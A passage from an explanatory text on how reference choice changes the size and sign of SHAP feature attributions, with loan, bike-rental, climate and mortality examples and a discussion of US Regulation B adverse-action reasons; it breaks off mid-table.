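A random-baseline attribution is an average of attributions against single references. If a feature's attribution is zero or positive against every reference, reweighting those references cannot make the average negative. Only adding new references could reverse the sign. In the moving company's hiring model, for example, the attribution for being a man is not negative against any single reference, so no choice of weights can make it negative overall.

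If the single-reference attributions include both signs, some weighting will produce either sign, since one could put nearly all the weight on one record. We can also find where the sign changes. Suppose one group of references gives a feature an attribution of $+a$ and another gives $-b$. When a share $p$ of the references comes from the second group, the average is $(1-p)a - pb$, which reaches zero at

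$$p = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

Suppose a lender's reference mixes a sample of all applicants with a sample of approved ones. An applicant's income has an attribution of +10 against the full sample and −10 against the approved sample, so its sign changes when the approved sample makes up half the mixture. The debt ratio has attributions of +5 and −10, so its sign changes at a third. If the approved sample makes up 40 percent, income gets +2 and the debt ratio gets −1. A small change in the mixture can therefore change which features appear to count against the applicant.

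This calculation relies only on averaging, so it works for any model. It does not apply to conditional Shapley values or to methods that draw each absent feature separately.

### A flip caused by another feature

When features interact, a feature's attribution can change sign even if the reference value for that feature stays the same. For $f = x_1 x_2$, the prediction at (1, 1) is 1. The reference (0, 1) differs from this case only in the first feature, so that feature gets the full difference in prediction, +1.

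Against the reference (0, −3), the gap is again 1, because the prediction there is also 0. Changing the first feature before the second moves the output from 0 to −3, and changing it after the second moves the output from 0 to 1. The average of −3 and +1 is −1, so the first feature's attribution is now negative. The second feature's attribution is +2.

Nair and colleagues' formula for two interacting features shows where the reversal happens. For the model $b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + b_{12}x_1x_2$, it can be written as

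$$\phi_1 = (x_1 - r_1)\left[b_1 + b_{12}\,\frac{x_2 + r_2}{2}\right]$$

The bracket is the effect of a one-unit rise in the first feature when the second is halfway between its values in the explained case and the reference. Changing $r_2$ moves this midpoint, and the attribution changes sign if the bracket passes through zero. In the example, this happens when $r_2$ falls below −1.

Suppose a model of flat prices adds $5,000 per floor in buildings with a lift and subtracts $15,000 per floor in buildings without one. It values a fifth-floor flat with a lift at $25,000 more than a ground-floor flat in the same building, and attributes the whole difference to height. If the reference is instead a ground-floor flat in a building without a lift, the Shapley attribution to height is −$25,000. This is the average of height's effect without a lift, −$75,000, and its effect with one, +$25,000. The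 owner could reasonably find the negative figure odd, since height makes this flat more valuable.

This kind of flip can happen only if raising the feature increases the model's output in some composites and decreases it in others, so it is impossible when the output always rises with the feature.

### Four distributions, one case

Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2026), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, compared four reference distributions on several formulas with three features, always explaining the case (1, 1, 1). The first distribution has independent features that average zero, and the second has the same averages but correlated features. The third is a narrow cloud around the explained case, and the fourth is a single record, whose results match a record of zeros. These are the attributions to the second feature under two of the formulas:

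| Reference distribution | $-2x_1 + 1.5x_2 + 0.5x_3$ | $-2\sin x_1 + 1.5\lvert x_2\rvert + 0.125x_3^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, centred on zero | 1.50 | 0.31 |
| Correlated, centred on zero | −0.03 | −0.48 |
| Narrow cloud around the case | 0 | 0.00 |
| Single record | 1.50 | 1.50 |

Herren and colleagues conclude that the choices are "far from interchangeable". The narrow cloud has a zero in the first column because the rule is linear and the cloud's average is the case itself.

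The negative figures in the correlated row come from conditional Shapley. The first formula rises with $x_2$, and the case's value of 1 is above the average of 0, so random-baseline Shapley would give +1.5 against any population with this average. Conditional Shapley also includes the information $x_2$ gives about the other features. The correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$ is 0.9, so learning that $x_2$ is 1 suggests that $x_1$ is about 0.9. The value of $x_2$ adds 1.5 to the expected prediction, and the implied value of $x_1$ subtracts 1.8. With $x_3$ and the different orders included, the attribution is about −0.02. This figure comes from an exact calculation, so the negative sign is not due to sampling error.

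*Explaining Risks* (2025) states that if adding a feature never lowers the payoff $v(S)$, the feature's Shapley value cannot be negative. In baseline Shapley, this condition is guaranteed when the model's output rises with the feature and the case's value for that feature is above the reference value, but in conditional Shapley it is not.

The second column shows the effect of spread. The single record and the independent population both average zero on $x_2$, but the attribution falls from 1.50 to 0.31 because the formula uses the size of $x_2$ and ignores its sign. In the population, that size averages about 0.8. If we doubled the population's spread, the average size would be about 1.6 and the attribution would be about −0.9, with the average of $x_2$ still at zero.

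### Mortality and climate

In *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022) explained a neural network's prediction for a 74-year-old man. The network uses data from a US health survey to predict whether a person will die within 15 years. When they compared him with everyone in the survey, age and sex received large attributions, since many of those people were younger or female. Epidemiologists would be unlikely to make that comparison, so they also compared him with older men. The attribution to sex disappeared because everyone in the comparison was male, while age received a smaller attribution and physical activity a larger one.

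Chen and colleagues then explained the predictions for many men aged 62 to 75. Against other older men, the attributions to age centred on zero, so age raised the predicted risk for some of these men and lowered it for others. We should expect the sign to change, because a 63-year-old is old for the general population but young for this group. They describe this as changing the question from what matters for older men relative to the general population to what matters relative to other older men.

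They also tested the two sets of attributions by replacing features with the older men's averages, in order of attribution, and tracking how the prediction changed. The attributions computed against older men did better. This is some evidence that they answer the second question, but the test favoured them because its replacement values came from the same group.

Mamalakis and colleagues found that changing the reference reversed the sign of the attributions across most of a world map. Their neural network takes a map of one year's surface temperatures from a climate simulation and estimates that year's global average temperature, excluding the natural variation that differs between simulations. For one simulated map of 2022, the estimate was 15.4°C. They explained this estimate against four references using Deep SHAP, which approximates Shapley attributions for neural networks, and a second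 method, which gave almost identical results.

| Reference map | Estimate for the reference | Gap to explain |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | about 0°C | +15.4°C |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3°C |
| 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0°C | −2.6°C |

The Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, the Southern Ocean and the northern Pacific had positive attributions when the reference was 1850–1880. The same regions were again the most important when the reference was 2070–2100, but their attributions were negative. Both results make sense because 2022 in the simulation was warmer than the nineteenth century and cooler than the end of the twenty-first. The all-zero reference instead highlighted a broad band on both sides of the equator, including parts of the deep tropics that the other references did not highlight. Attributions against this reference explain why the Earth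 is not at freezing point, which is probably not what a climate scientist wants to know about 2022.

Mamalakis and colleagues welcome this dependence because each reference lets them study a different scientific question. They think the choice matters less when a model sorts cases into classes, since the boundary between classes already provides the contrast. For those models, they recommend a single uninformative reference. I doubt this because the lender in the loan example has a fixed boundary at 50, and the signs for income and the debt ratio still depend on which applicants serve as references.

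### Is it a flaw if distant cases can reverse a sign?

Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025), in *VARSHAP*, argue that it is. They created artificial data for 11,000 patients in three groups, A, B and C, with two measurements per patient. In the first dataset, the outcome was $x_1 + 0.2x_2$ for everyone. In the second, it changed to $x_1 - 0.05x_1x_2$ for the 5,000 patients in group C and stayed the same for groups A and B.

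The researchers explained the prediction for a patient at (0, 0), the centre of group A. With the first dataset, SHAP gave both measurements positive attributions. With the second, the attribution to $x_2$ was negative, although the model behaved the same way around this patient. The reversal appeared both in trained neural networks and when the true formulas were programmed directly, so training errors do not explain it. The researchers call it an "inherent flaw" in SHAP that changes in group C can alter the explanation for a patient far from that group.

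The obvious reply is that the question changed, although the experiment altered group C's outcomes and left the patients' measurements alone. The references were still the same kinds of patients, but the model's predictions for many of them were different, which changed the foil even though the fact to be explained was the same.

A model with one feature shows why the attribution has to respond to the model's output at the reference. Suppose a lender gives one point for every $1,000 of income, and we compare an applicant who earns $60,000 with a reference who earns $90,000. Income gets 60 − 90 = −30. The lender then decides that its small loans don't suit high earners and gives everyone above $80,000 a score of 40. Scores for incomes around $60,000 don't change, but the applicant now scores 20 points more than the reference, so income gets +20. A negative attribution would now be wrong, because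 the applicant has the higher score.

The charge is fairer against the way people read attributions. Someone who sees a negative attribution to $x_2$ may conclude that a higher $x_2$ would lower the prediction. For the patient at (0, 0), it would raise the prediction by 0.2 per unit in both datasets. The positive attribution in the first dataset was not evidence of this either. Given the positive weight, the linear rule implies only that the references had a lower average $x_2$ than the patient. With other patients as references, the attribution could have been negative under the same model.

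*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that if the class of possible models is rich enough, then for any way the output could vary with a feature near the explained case, and any number as that feature's attribution, some model in the class has both. The theorem covers every method that is linear and whose attributions add up to the gap, including baseline and random-baseline Shapley. To infer a direction from the sign, we need to know something else about the model, for example that its output never falls when the feature rises.

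When two methods disagree, one of the answers can be plainly wrong once somebody has said whether they want a comparison with other patients or the effect of a small change. So I would not go quite as far as Sarpong and Commey, who hold that the question of which method is correct is usually ill-posed.

Gajewski and colleagues' own method, VARSHAP, varies the features slightly around the explained case and measures how much the spread of predictions shrinks when each feature is held fixed. Its scores barely changed between the two datasets. VARSHAP avoids the reversal partly because its scores do not show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction. In a linear model, the size of a feature's score is its squared weight times the variance of the small changes, so weights of 0.2 and −0.2 get the same score. LIME, an older method that fits a simple linear model around the case, does show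 direction and was also stable, but it did worse in another of Gajewski and colleagues' tests, where it gave substantial credit to a feature that had no effect.

The researchers also ranked eight versions of these methods on benchmark tests. Some of these tests replace features and check whether the prediction changes as the attributions imply, so the replacement values serve as the test's own reference. On one such test, with random replacement values, Kernel SHAP ranked better when it used real data as references (an average rank of 2.13) than when it used zeros (5.63). With a fixed "black" replacement value, the order reversed, with average ranks of 6.63 for real data and 3.75 for zeros.

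## What does an average over many references hide?

Suppose the declined applicant earns $60,000, half of the lender's references earn $30,000, and the other half earn $90,000. Income gets +30 points against each of the lower earners and −30 against each of the higher earners, so its average attribution is zero. A feature the model ignores also averages zero. We therefore cannot tell from the average whether a feature never affects the comparison or shifts it by 30 points every time.

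The same can happen to the whole explanation. If an applicant's score equals the population's average score, the attributions must add up to zero, even if the applicant's score is far from every reference's score.

### Bike rentals at nine in the evening

Merrick and Taly found this kind of cancellation in a model that predicts hourly bicycle rentals from the hour of the day, the temperature, the humidity, the season and whether it is a working day. They explained a prediction of 210 rentals for 9 p.m. on a day in May 2012, using the other hours in their 2012 test data as references. The average prediction for those references was 151. Temperature received 47 of the difference, humidity 7, the hour 3, the season 2 and the working day 1.

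These figures suggest that the time of day hardly matters. But in over 60 percent of the single comparisons, the hour had the largest attribution of the five features, ignoring signs. Merrick and Taly sorted the references into five groups with similar attributions, which show where the effect went:

| Share of references | Average prediction | Hour | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27.6% | 28 | +140 | +32 |
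| 32.5% | 131 | +31 | +38 |
| 16.5% | 128 | −57 | +107 |
| 12.9% | 309 | −86 | +14 |
| 10.5% | 375 | −247 | +58 |

The references that average 28 rentals are probably night hours, and nine in the evening is busy by comparison. Those that average 375 are probably commuting hours, when far more people want a bicycle. The positive and negative attributions to the hour nearly cancel. If we ignore the signs and weight each group by its size, the attribution to the hour averages about 95 rentals and the attribution to temperature about 47. Temperature has the larger ordinary average only because its attributions are positive in all five groups.

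### A confidence interval for the average

Software often uses a sample of the reference population to save time, so the average it reports is an estimate. Merrick and Taly calculate a 95 percent confidence interval for it from the single comparisons:

$$\bar\phi_i \pm 1.96\,\frac{s_i}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of references in the sample, and $\bar\phi_i$ and $s_i$ are the average and standard deviation of feature $i$'s attributions against them. If we drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the population's average. Calculating the interval requires no further runs of the model.

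With a sample of 100 references, the hour's average attribution was −10 rentals, and the interval ran from −36 to 15. With the full test set, the interval ran from 0.0 to 5.1. The second interval is a tenth as wide, which by the formula requires about a hundred times as many references.

The first interval implies a standard deviation of about 130 rentals. Adding references narrows the interval but barely changes this spread. An analyst could therefore know the average very precisely even though it describes few of the actual comparisons. For example, one interval runs from 0.0 to 5.1, but the hour's attribution in a typical comparison is many times larger.

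We can also use the formula to work out how many references we need. In the loan example, a sample of 100 just-passing applicants could make income's attribution positive when it should be −2. With the same spread of incomes, we need at least 385 references to keep the whole interval below zero.

For models with many features, the software may also sample the orders in which features change. Merrick and Taly draw new orders for each reference and apply the same formula to the results, so the interval accounts for both kinds of sampling. The method assumes that each estimate is right on average. Merrick and Taly knew of no proof that this holds for Kernel SHAP, which estimates attributions by regression on a sample of feature sets. *SHAP@k* (2023) applies the formula to repeated random estimates of one attribution, with $N$ as the number of repetitions.

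The lender cannot tell from any of these intervals that it chose the wrong population. If the question is about approved applicants but the references come from all applicants, a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of +10 for income, when the relevant figure is −10. Each interval also applies to a single explained case. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* deals with a different average, a feature's importance over many explained cases.

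### Grouping the references

Merrick and Taly form their groups by calculating a separate set of attributions for each reference. They then apply k-means clustering, which divides the sets into a chosen number of groups so that each set is close to the average of its group. Two references that describe quite different people can be in the same group if their attributions are similar.

They applied this to the educated person with a surprisingly low estimated chance of earning more than $50,000. The attributions imply an estimate of about 0.06, compared with a population average of 0.24.

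| | All references | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of references | 100% | 10.2% | 55.3% | 4.4% | 28.0% | 2.1% |
| Average estimate | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| Attribution to marital status | −0.10 | −0.28 | −0.01 | −0.12 | −0.21 | −0.14 |
| Attribution to relationship | −0.04 | −0.15 | 0.01 | −0.04 | −0.09 | −0.04 |
| Attribution to capital gains | −0.03 | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.70 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
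| Attribution to education | −0.01 | −0.15 | 0.00 | −0.06 | 0.08 | −0.47 |
| Attribution to age | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.02 | −0.01 | −0.03 | 0.03 |

More than half of the references are in group 2, whose estimates are about as low as this person's. Comparisons with this group leave almost no difference to explain, and their near-zero attributions pull the average toward zero. Without group 2, the attribution to marital status would be about −0.21 instead of −0.10.

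Group 3 accounts for nearly all of the average attribution to capital gains, since 4.4 percent of −0.70 is −0.03. The model gives these people an estimate close to 1, and capital gains explain most of the difference between their estimates and this person's. Their attributions nearly disappear in the average because few people in the data have capital gains. This is dilution again, with no positive attributions to cancel the negative ones.

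Education does show cancellation. Its average of −0.01 combines +0.08 in group 4 with negative values in groups 1, 3 and 5. The person is better educated than most people in the data, so if the model's estimate rises with education, the −0.47 in group 5 means that at least some references there have even more education. Group 1 has the same average estimate as group 5, but marital status matters most there, followed by relationship and education equally. The answer to "why is this person's estimate lower than mine?" can therefore differ a lot between two people with the same estimate.

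Small groups are also easy to miss in a small sample. About one in eight random samples of 100 references would contain nobody from group 5. An interval calculated from such a sample would not reflect the missing group, because it uses only the variation within the sample.

The number of groups is a matter of judgement. Merrick and Taly chose five arbitrarily, after seeing that more groups make the summary more precise but longer. K-means will also divide attributions that vary smoothly and have no natural groups, so a table like this one does not prove that five kinds of comparison exist. The groups also mean little until someone looks up who belongs to each. *GRANITE* (2026) instead divides the possible inputs into regions where different explanation methods agree, and defines each region by feature values from the start.

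A simpler precaution is to look at the spread of the attributions before relying on their average. Merrick and Taly recommend at least a plot of the individual attributions, their variance and their interquartile range (the range of the middle half of the values).

### What changes when the software draws new references

Many people use about 100 references. The SHAP documentation suggested that number, and the Kernel SHAP software displayed a warning when a user supplied more.

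Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, measured how much the attributions vary at different sample sizes. They trained a neural network to predict deaths in intensive care and explained its predictions for 13,476 admissions. For each sample size from 100 to 1,000, they repeated the explanations with 100 random sets of references. The variance of the attributions to age, summed over the admissions, fell from 153 with 100 references to 11 with 1,000, which is roughly the tenfold fall the formula predicts. When they ranked the features by importance, the top and bottom of the ranking were more stable than the middle.

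In *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*, Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024) give the example that an estimate from random sampling may need 100 records for a 10 percent error and 10,000 for a 1 percent error. They instead select records that together resemble the full dataset as closely as possible. This often gave the same accuracy with half or a third as many records.

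*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, a study from January 2026, examines how often such noise changes the features at the top of an explanation. The researchers trained five kinds of model on four datasets and explained predictions with 100 references. They used one seed, a number that makes a computer repeat the same random choices, for training the model and another for drawing the references.

To measure the effect of the references, they kept the trained model fixed and explained each prediction with five different reference seeds, which gave ten pairs of explanations to compare. To measure the effect of training, they kept the reference seed fixed and retrained the model. Retraining generally changed the explanations more on the two small datasets, with 392 and 988 people, while new references generally changed them more on the two large ones, with about 45,000 people each.

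Some of the largest changes occurred with FT-Transformer, a neural network. When only the reference seed changed, the three features with the largest attributions differed in 24 to 30 percent of pairs on three datasets and in 49 percent on the fourth, a credit dataset called Give Me Some Credit. On that dataset, the top feature alone differed in 42.9 percent of pairs, and for about two-thirds of the people it was not the same in all five runs. Choosing references by Baniecki and colleagues' method reduced the 42.9 percent to 32.0 percent.

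The attributions changed much less than the rankings. For almost every pair of attribution sets, the distance between the two did not exceed a benchmark for random variation. A small change can reorder features whose attributions are nearly equal. Someone who reads only "the three main reasons" can't tell that the fourth was almost as large.

The reference seed did not perfectly isolate the choice of references, because Kernel SHAP may also sample which sets of features to evaluate, and the seed did not control that step. This matters mainly for the German Credit dataset, which has 16 features. The other three datasets have at most ten, few enough for the software to evaluate every set. The researchers also used all the training records as references, which removes any variation from drawing them. The disagreement then rounded to zero on the diabetes dataset. On German Credit, the top three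 features still differed in about 9 to 13 percent of pairs for the two neural networks, so the sampling of feature sets probably caused the remaining disagreement.

Using more references reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. On Give Me Some Credit, the share of pairs with a different top three fell from 49 percent with 100 references to 19 percent with 1,600.

The researchers also tried replacing the training records with 100 typical points from k-means clustering. Repeated runs then agreed closely with each other, but often gave a different explanation from the full training data. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from the full-data result in 89 percent of comparisons, against 6 percent for random references. The typical points form a different reference population, so the attributions answer a different question. Any fixed rule for picking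 references makes the result repeatable, even if those references are the wrong comparison.

### When the choice of reference data matters little

Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) seem to disagree with these findings. They argue in *RelShap* that drawing references from the training data rather than the full dataset makes a negligible difference, as long as the two have similar distributions. Their method excludes composite inputs that break a rule in the underlying database, such as a 35-year-old whose life stage is "older". Lee and Stoyanovich also worked on the multiplicity study.

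The two positions fit together once we separate two sources of error. Let $D^*$ be the population that the question is about, $D$ the population from which the software draws, and $\hat\phi_i$ the attribution it reports. Then

$$\hat\phi_i - \phi_i(D^*) = \bigl[\hat\phi_i - \phi_i(D)\bigr] + \bigl[\phi_i(D) - \phi_i(D^*)\bigr]$$

The first bracket is the sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows. The second is the difference between the two populations, which does not depend on sample size. The multiplicity study measures variation in the first bracket, while Lee and colleagues' remark is about the second.

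The loan formula shows how much these effects can differ in size. Suppose the full dataset has 45,000 applicants, the training data are a random 80 percent of them, and incomes have a standard deviation of $20,000. Average income in the training data will typically differ from that in the full dataset by about $50, which changes the attribution to income by 0.05 points. Drawing only 100 references from either dataset adds a typical error of two points. Using only approved applicants as references, instead of all applicants, changes the attribution by 20 points, from +10 to −10.

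A theorem by Baniecki and colleagues supports the remark for models in general. If the size of the model's output is bounded, replacing one set of references with another changes the average output for any set of present features by at most that bound times the distance between the two distributions. Similar distributions therefore give similar attributions, though the rankings may differ when two features are nearly tied.

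Lee and colleagues set aside large differences between distributions and acknowledge that skewed or manipulated references can badly distort an explanation. Their remark is a good reason not to worry about whether the references come from the training data or the full data, but it does not justify using a small sample or apply to the choice between all applicants and approved ones.

### What an explanation should disclose

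Sarpong and Commey end their July 2026 survey with a checklist of ten things to report alongside an attribution:

1. The model and the output it explains.
2. What counts as a feature, and any rescaling or loss of signs in the display.
3. The reference or reference population, and the number of references drawn.
4. How the method fills in absent features.
5. How it chooses the sets or orders of features to evaluate.
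6. Which axioms the method satisfies.
7. The approximation error, with sample sizes, random seeds and variance estimates where feasible.
8. Whether the attributions change when somebody scrambles the model's parameters or training data.
9. A measure of how well the attributions reflect the model's behaviour, and a measure of their stability.
10. The known weaknesses of the method that apply to the case.

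They consider an attribution's dependence on its reference a fault only if the researcher does not name the reference or presents the result as the only correct one. The checklist is their own proposal, and no professional body has adopted it.

One of their worked examples shows how easily a reader could misunderstand a completed checklist. A credit model is explained with 1,000 references from the training data, and the entry for approximation is "exact computation; no sampling error". The algorithm is exact for those 1,000 references, but another 1,000 would give slightly different attributions. With the loan formula and the same spread of incomes, the 95 percent interval for income's attribution would be about 1.2 points either side of the average. The entry would be correct only if the lender's question were about those 1,000 people.

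The checklist also has no item for how much the attributions vary from one reference to another. A report on the bike rentals could complete all ten items and still list the contribution of the hour of the day as 3 rentals. The report would be more useful if it added that the hour contributes +140 against the quietest group of hours and −247 against the busiest.

For variation between runs, *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* offers a sample report on one German Credit applicant, to whom the model gave a 94 percent probability of being a bad risk. It lists each feature's range over five runs:

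| Feature | Attribution | Rank | Runs in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1 to 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Checking account | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1 to 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit amount | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1 to 6 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit history | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3 to 11 | 3 of 5 |
| Loan duration | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2 to 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2 to 11 | 1 of 5 |

A single run would have produced three main reasons for this applicant, with no sign that another run might replace them. The researchers suggest calling a feature stable if it reaches the top three in at least four of the five runs. This applicant had no stable features, while the median applicant in the dataset had three.

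## Should a declined borrower be compared with all applicants, approved applicants or those who barely passed?

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US lender takes an "adverse action" when it refuses an application or worsens the terms of an existing account. It must then either send the applicant specific reasons like these or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. Regulation B contains the detailed rules, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B* explains how the bureau interprets them.

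Comment 9(b)(2)-5 of the commentary describes two acceptable ways for a lender that uses a credit score to choose the reasons. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average of applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the minimum passing score. It can instead use the average of all applicants for this comparison. Any other method is acceptable if its results are substantially similar to those of either one.

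On a scorecard that adds up points for each factor, both calculations are random-baseline Shapley attributions. Each subtracts the group's average points for a factor from the applicant's points for it. A model whose features interact has no separate score for each factor, so a lender using one needs an attribution method before it can apply the comment.

### A rule from 1983

The rule dates from when the Federal Reserve was responsible for Regulation B. The Federal Reserve Board's *Regulation B interpretations adopted and three previously proposed amendments withdrawn* (1982) announced a set of interpretations, and the one on choosing reasons took effect in 1983. The Bureau took over the regulation in 2011 and reissued it in the Federal Register as *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011).

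The rule is still in force. The current version of the commentary, which took effect on July 21, 2026, contains both methods. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes a 2026 final rule that removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group, even if nobody meant to discriminate. The final rule did not change the duty to give reasons.

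In its 2022 and 2023 circulars on AI, the Bureau told lenders that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full when a complex algorithm makes the decision. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023) gives an example. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where the customer shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague a reason. The lender would have to give details such as the type of shop or the goods. Shanklin and colleagues report that the Bureau withdrew both circulars in 2025, but lenders still have the duty, which rests on the Act and on Regulation B.

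An applicant cannot tell from a notice which comparison the lender used. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The Bureau also thinks that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. But the lender must name factors that it actually scored, and it may not leave out a principal one. The choice of reference therefore affects which reasons the applicant is given.

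The Act protects a lender from civil liability if it follows the commentary in good faith. A lender that uses a scorecard therefore has little legal reason to prefer one of the two named comparisons to the other.

### Two permitted comparisons, two different notices

The loan formula shows how much the two methods can differ. All applicants average $50,000 in income, a debt ratio of 40 percent and eight years of credit history. Applicants who barely passed average $62,000, 30 percent and ten years. The table compares three people with each group. The first is the declined applicant from the earlier examples, and the other two also scored below the pass mark of 50. The attributions are listed in the order income, debt ratio, credit history.

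| Declined applicant | Score | Against all applicants | Against just-passing applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: $60,000, 35%, 4 years | 33 | +10, +5, −8 | −2, −5, −12 |
| Second: $48,000, 38%, 6 years | 22 | −2, +2, −4 | −14, −8, −8 |
| Third: $60,000, 35%, 8 years | 41 | +10, +5, 0 | −2, −5, −4 |

Credit history is the main reason for declining the first applicant in both comparisons. It is the only reason when the applicant is compared with all applicants, because the applicant's income and debt ratio are better than average. The lender could list all three factors if it compared the applicant with those who barely passed.

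For the second applicant, the main reason changes from credit history to income. Changing the reference group lowers the attributions to income by 12 points, debt ratio by 10 and credit history by 4. These shifts are the same for every applicant because only the group averages change. Income therefore overtakes credit history as a reason if it trailed by less than eight points in the comparison with all applicants. That gap was two points for the second applicant and 18 for the first.

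The third applicant scores at or above the average of all applicants on every factor. The all-applicant method, as the Bureau words it, therefore gives this person no reason for the refusal. This can happen only if the average applicant would also fail, as in this example, where the average score is 26.

If every reference applicant was approved, a declined applicant must have at least one negative attribution. The declined applicant scores lower than each reference, and Shapley attributions add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the average reference score, so their sum is negative. This is true whatever formula the model uses.

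FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models* (2026), a guide from a US research organisation, describes the all-applicant method a little differently. In that version, the lender discloses the factors on which the applicant "performed least well" compared with the average. The third applicant's main reason would then be credit history, which is exactly average. That reason would make sense to the applicant only if they knew that average applicants are declined.

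The comparison with all applicants does have practical advantages. It draws on more records, and the averages do not change when the lender moves its pass mark. If the lender raises the pass mark in a recession, the just-passing group will consist of stronger applicants, and reasons based on a comparison with that group may change even though the scorecard has not. A lender using the just-passing group also has to decide what "slightly above" means, since the commentary contains no figure.

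Some lenders avoid this by using the highest achievable score as the reference, which FinRegLab lists as a third approach. Suppose the lender in the example stops adding points at an income of $150,000 and at 20 years of credit history, and the best debt ratio is zero. The first applicant is 90 points short on income, 35 on the debt ratio and 32 on credit history. Income becomes the main reason, mostly because so many points are available for it. Income is not this applicant's main reason under either of the Bureau's two methods, so it is hard to call the results substantially similar.

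### Approved applicants as the reference

By default, much SHAP software draws its references at random from the data used to develop the model. FinRegLab reports that many lenders instead use approved applicants, because the notice has to explain why the lender denied an application. Others use all applicants, known as the "through the door" population.

A lender that uses all approved applicants as the comparison group depends on the clause about substantially similar results in comment 9(b)(2)-5, because that group is not one of the two in the comment. In the loan example, approved applicants average 65 points. The first applicant's attributions against them add up to −32, although the applicant missed the pass mark by only 17. The other 15 points are the gap between the pass mark and the approved applicants' average.

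That extra distance comes from income and the debt ratio. Approved applicants earn $8,000 more than just-passing applicants and have a debt ratio five points lower, but their credit histories are the same length. Using approved applicants as the reference therefore makes everyone's income and debt ratio look worse and doesn't change the attribution to credit history. When the third applicant is compared with just-passing applicants, the debt ratio is the main reason for the decline, at −5. When the same applicant is compared with approved applicants, income and the debt ratio tie at −10.

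### The method from Wells Fargo

Nair and colleagues, then at Wells Fargo, calculate baseline Shapley attributions with a single acceptable record as the reference. The bank later filed a patent application for the procedure. Their model predicts a probability of default $p$, and they explain its log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A feature with a positive attribution raises the predicted risk and so counts against the applicant.

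Their calculation works with any acceptable reference, and they discuss several:

- A record with the best or nearly the best value of every feature. They describe this as common practice.
- A record built from percentiles, such as the median of each feature, which they consider arguably more reasonable.
- The point on the decision boundary nearest to the applicant, where the model would just approve the loan. This shows the applicant the smallest changes that would have been enough.
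- The nearest such point that differs from the applicant only in some features, for cases where the applicant can change some things more easily than others.

They see two difficulties with the nearest point. The lender estimates the boundary from data, so its position is uncertain. The reference also differs from one applicant to the next, which could be hard to explain to customers. (References that depend on the model's own decision in this way have a literature of their own, on counterfactual explanations.)

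For their worked example, they chose a favourable record built from the 75th percentile of each feature. Its predicted probability of default is 0.016, and the lender approves anyone at 0.25 or below. They explain two declined applicants, after combining closely related features into groups:

| | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability of default | 0.294 | 0.858 |
| Distance from the reference (log-odds) | 3.24 | 5.91 |
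| Distance from the approval limit (log-odds) | 0.22 | 2.90 |
| Attribution to length of credit history | 1.93 | 1.79 |
| Attribution to credit inquiries | 1.17 | 0.00 |
| Attribution to late payments | 0.00 | 4.48 |
| Attribution to balances | 0.13 | −0.33 |
| Attribution to use of available credit | 0.02 | −0.02 |

The approval limit is a probability of 0.25, or −1.10 in log-odds. Applicant A missed it by 0.22, but the attributions explain a difference of 3.24. About 93 percent of that difference is the distance between the approval limit and a very safe borrower. If the reference were borrowers who just passed, the attributions would explain little more than 0.22, and that small difference could come from other features.

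For Applicant B, about half of the explained difference lies beyond the approval limit. Because B is far from approval, a reference well past the limit distorts the explanation less than it would for someone who was nearly approved.

Three of the model's ten features measure late payments. Without grouping, they take three of the top four places for Applicant B, and the lender would give much the same reason three times in the notice. Grouping also lets Nair and colleagues avoid unrealistic composites, such as a record with many overdue accounts and no overdue debt.

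### Passing applicants with a similar record

A lender that compares declined borrowers with applicants who barely passed still has to choose which of those applicants to use. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) tests two ways of choosing them. Sudjianto was also one of the Wells Fargo researchers.

The simulated credit records had six groups of features: revolving credit (credit cards and similar accounts), late payments, age of the credit file, recent applications for credit, instalment debt and public records such as bankruptcies. Each of the five runs used 300,000 records. The model was an ensemble of decision trees, each of which sorts applicants through a series of yes-or-no questions to an end point, or leaf. The lender declined the riskiest 20 percent. The just-passing band covered predicted log-odds up to 0.3 below the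 cutoff and contained between 2,199 and 2,564 records in each run.

The researchers explained 400 declined applicants in each run and compared each with 50 references from the band. They first drew the references at random. Then they chose the 50 that shared the most leaves with the applicant, who tend to have similar values on the features the trees use. Two companion manuscripts by Sudjianto, also from 2026, discuss such similarity-based references.

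One applicant had an account at least 90 days past due and was using 53 percent of a $30,809 credit limit. The attributions are in log-odds of default, so positive ones again count against the applicant.

| | Applicant | Random references | Similar references |
|---|---|---|---|
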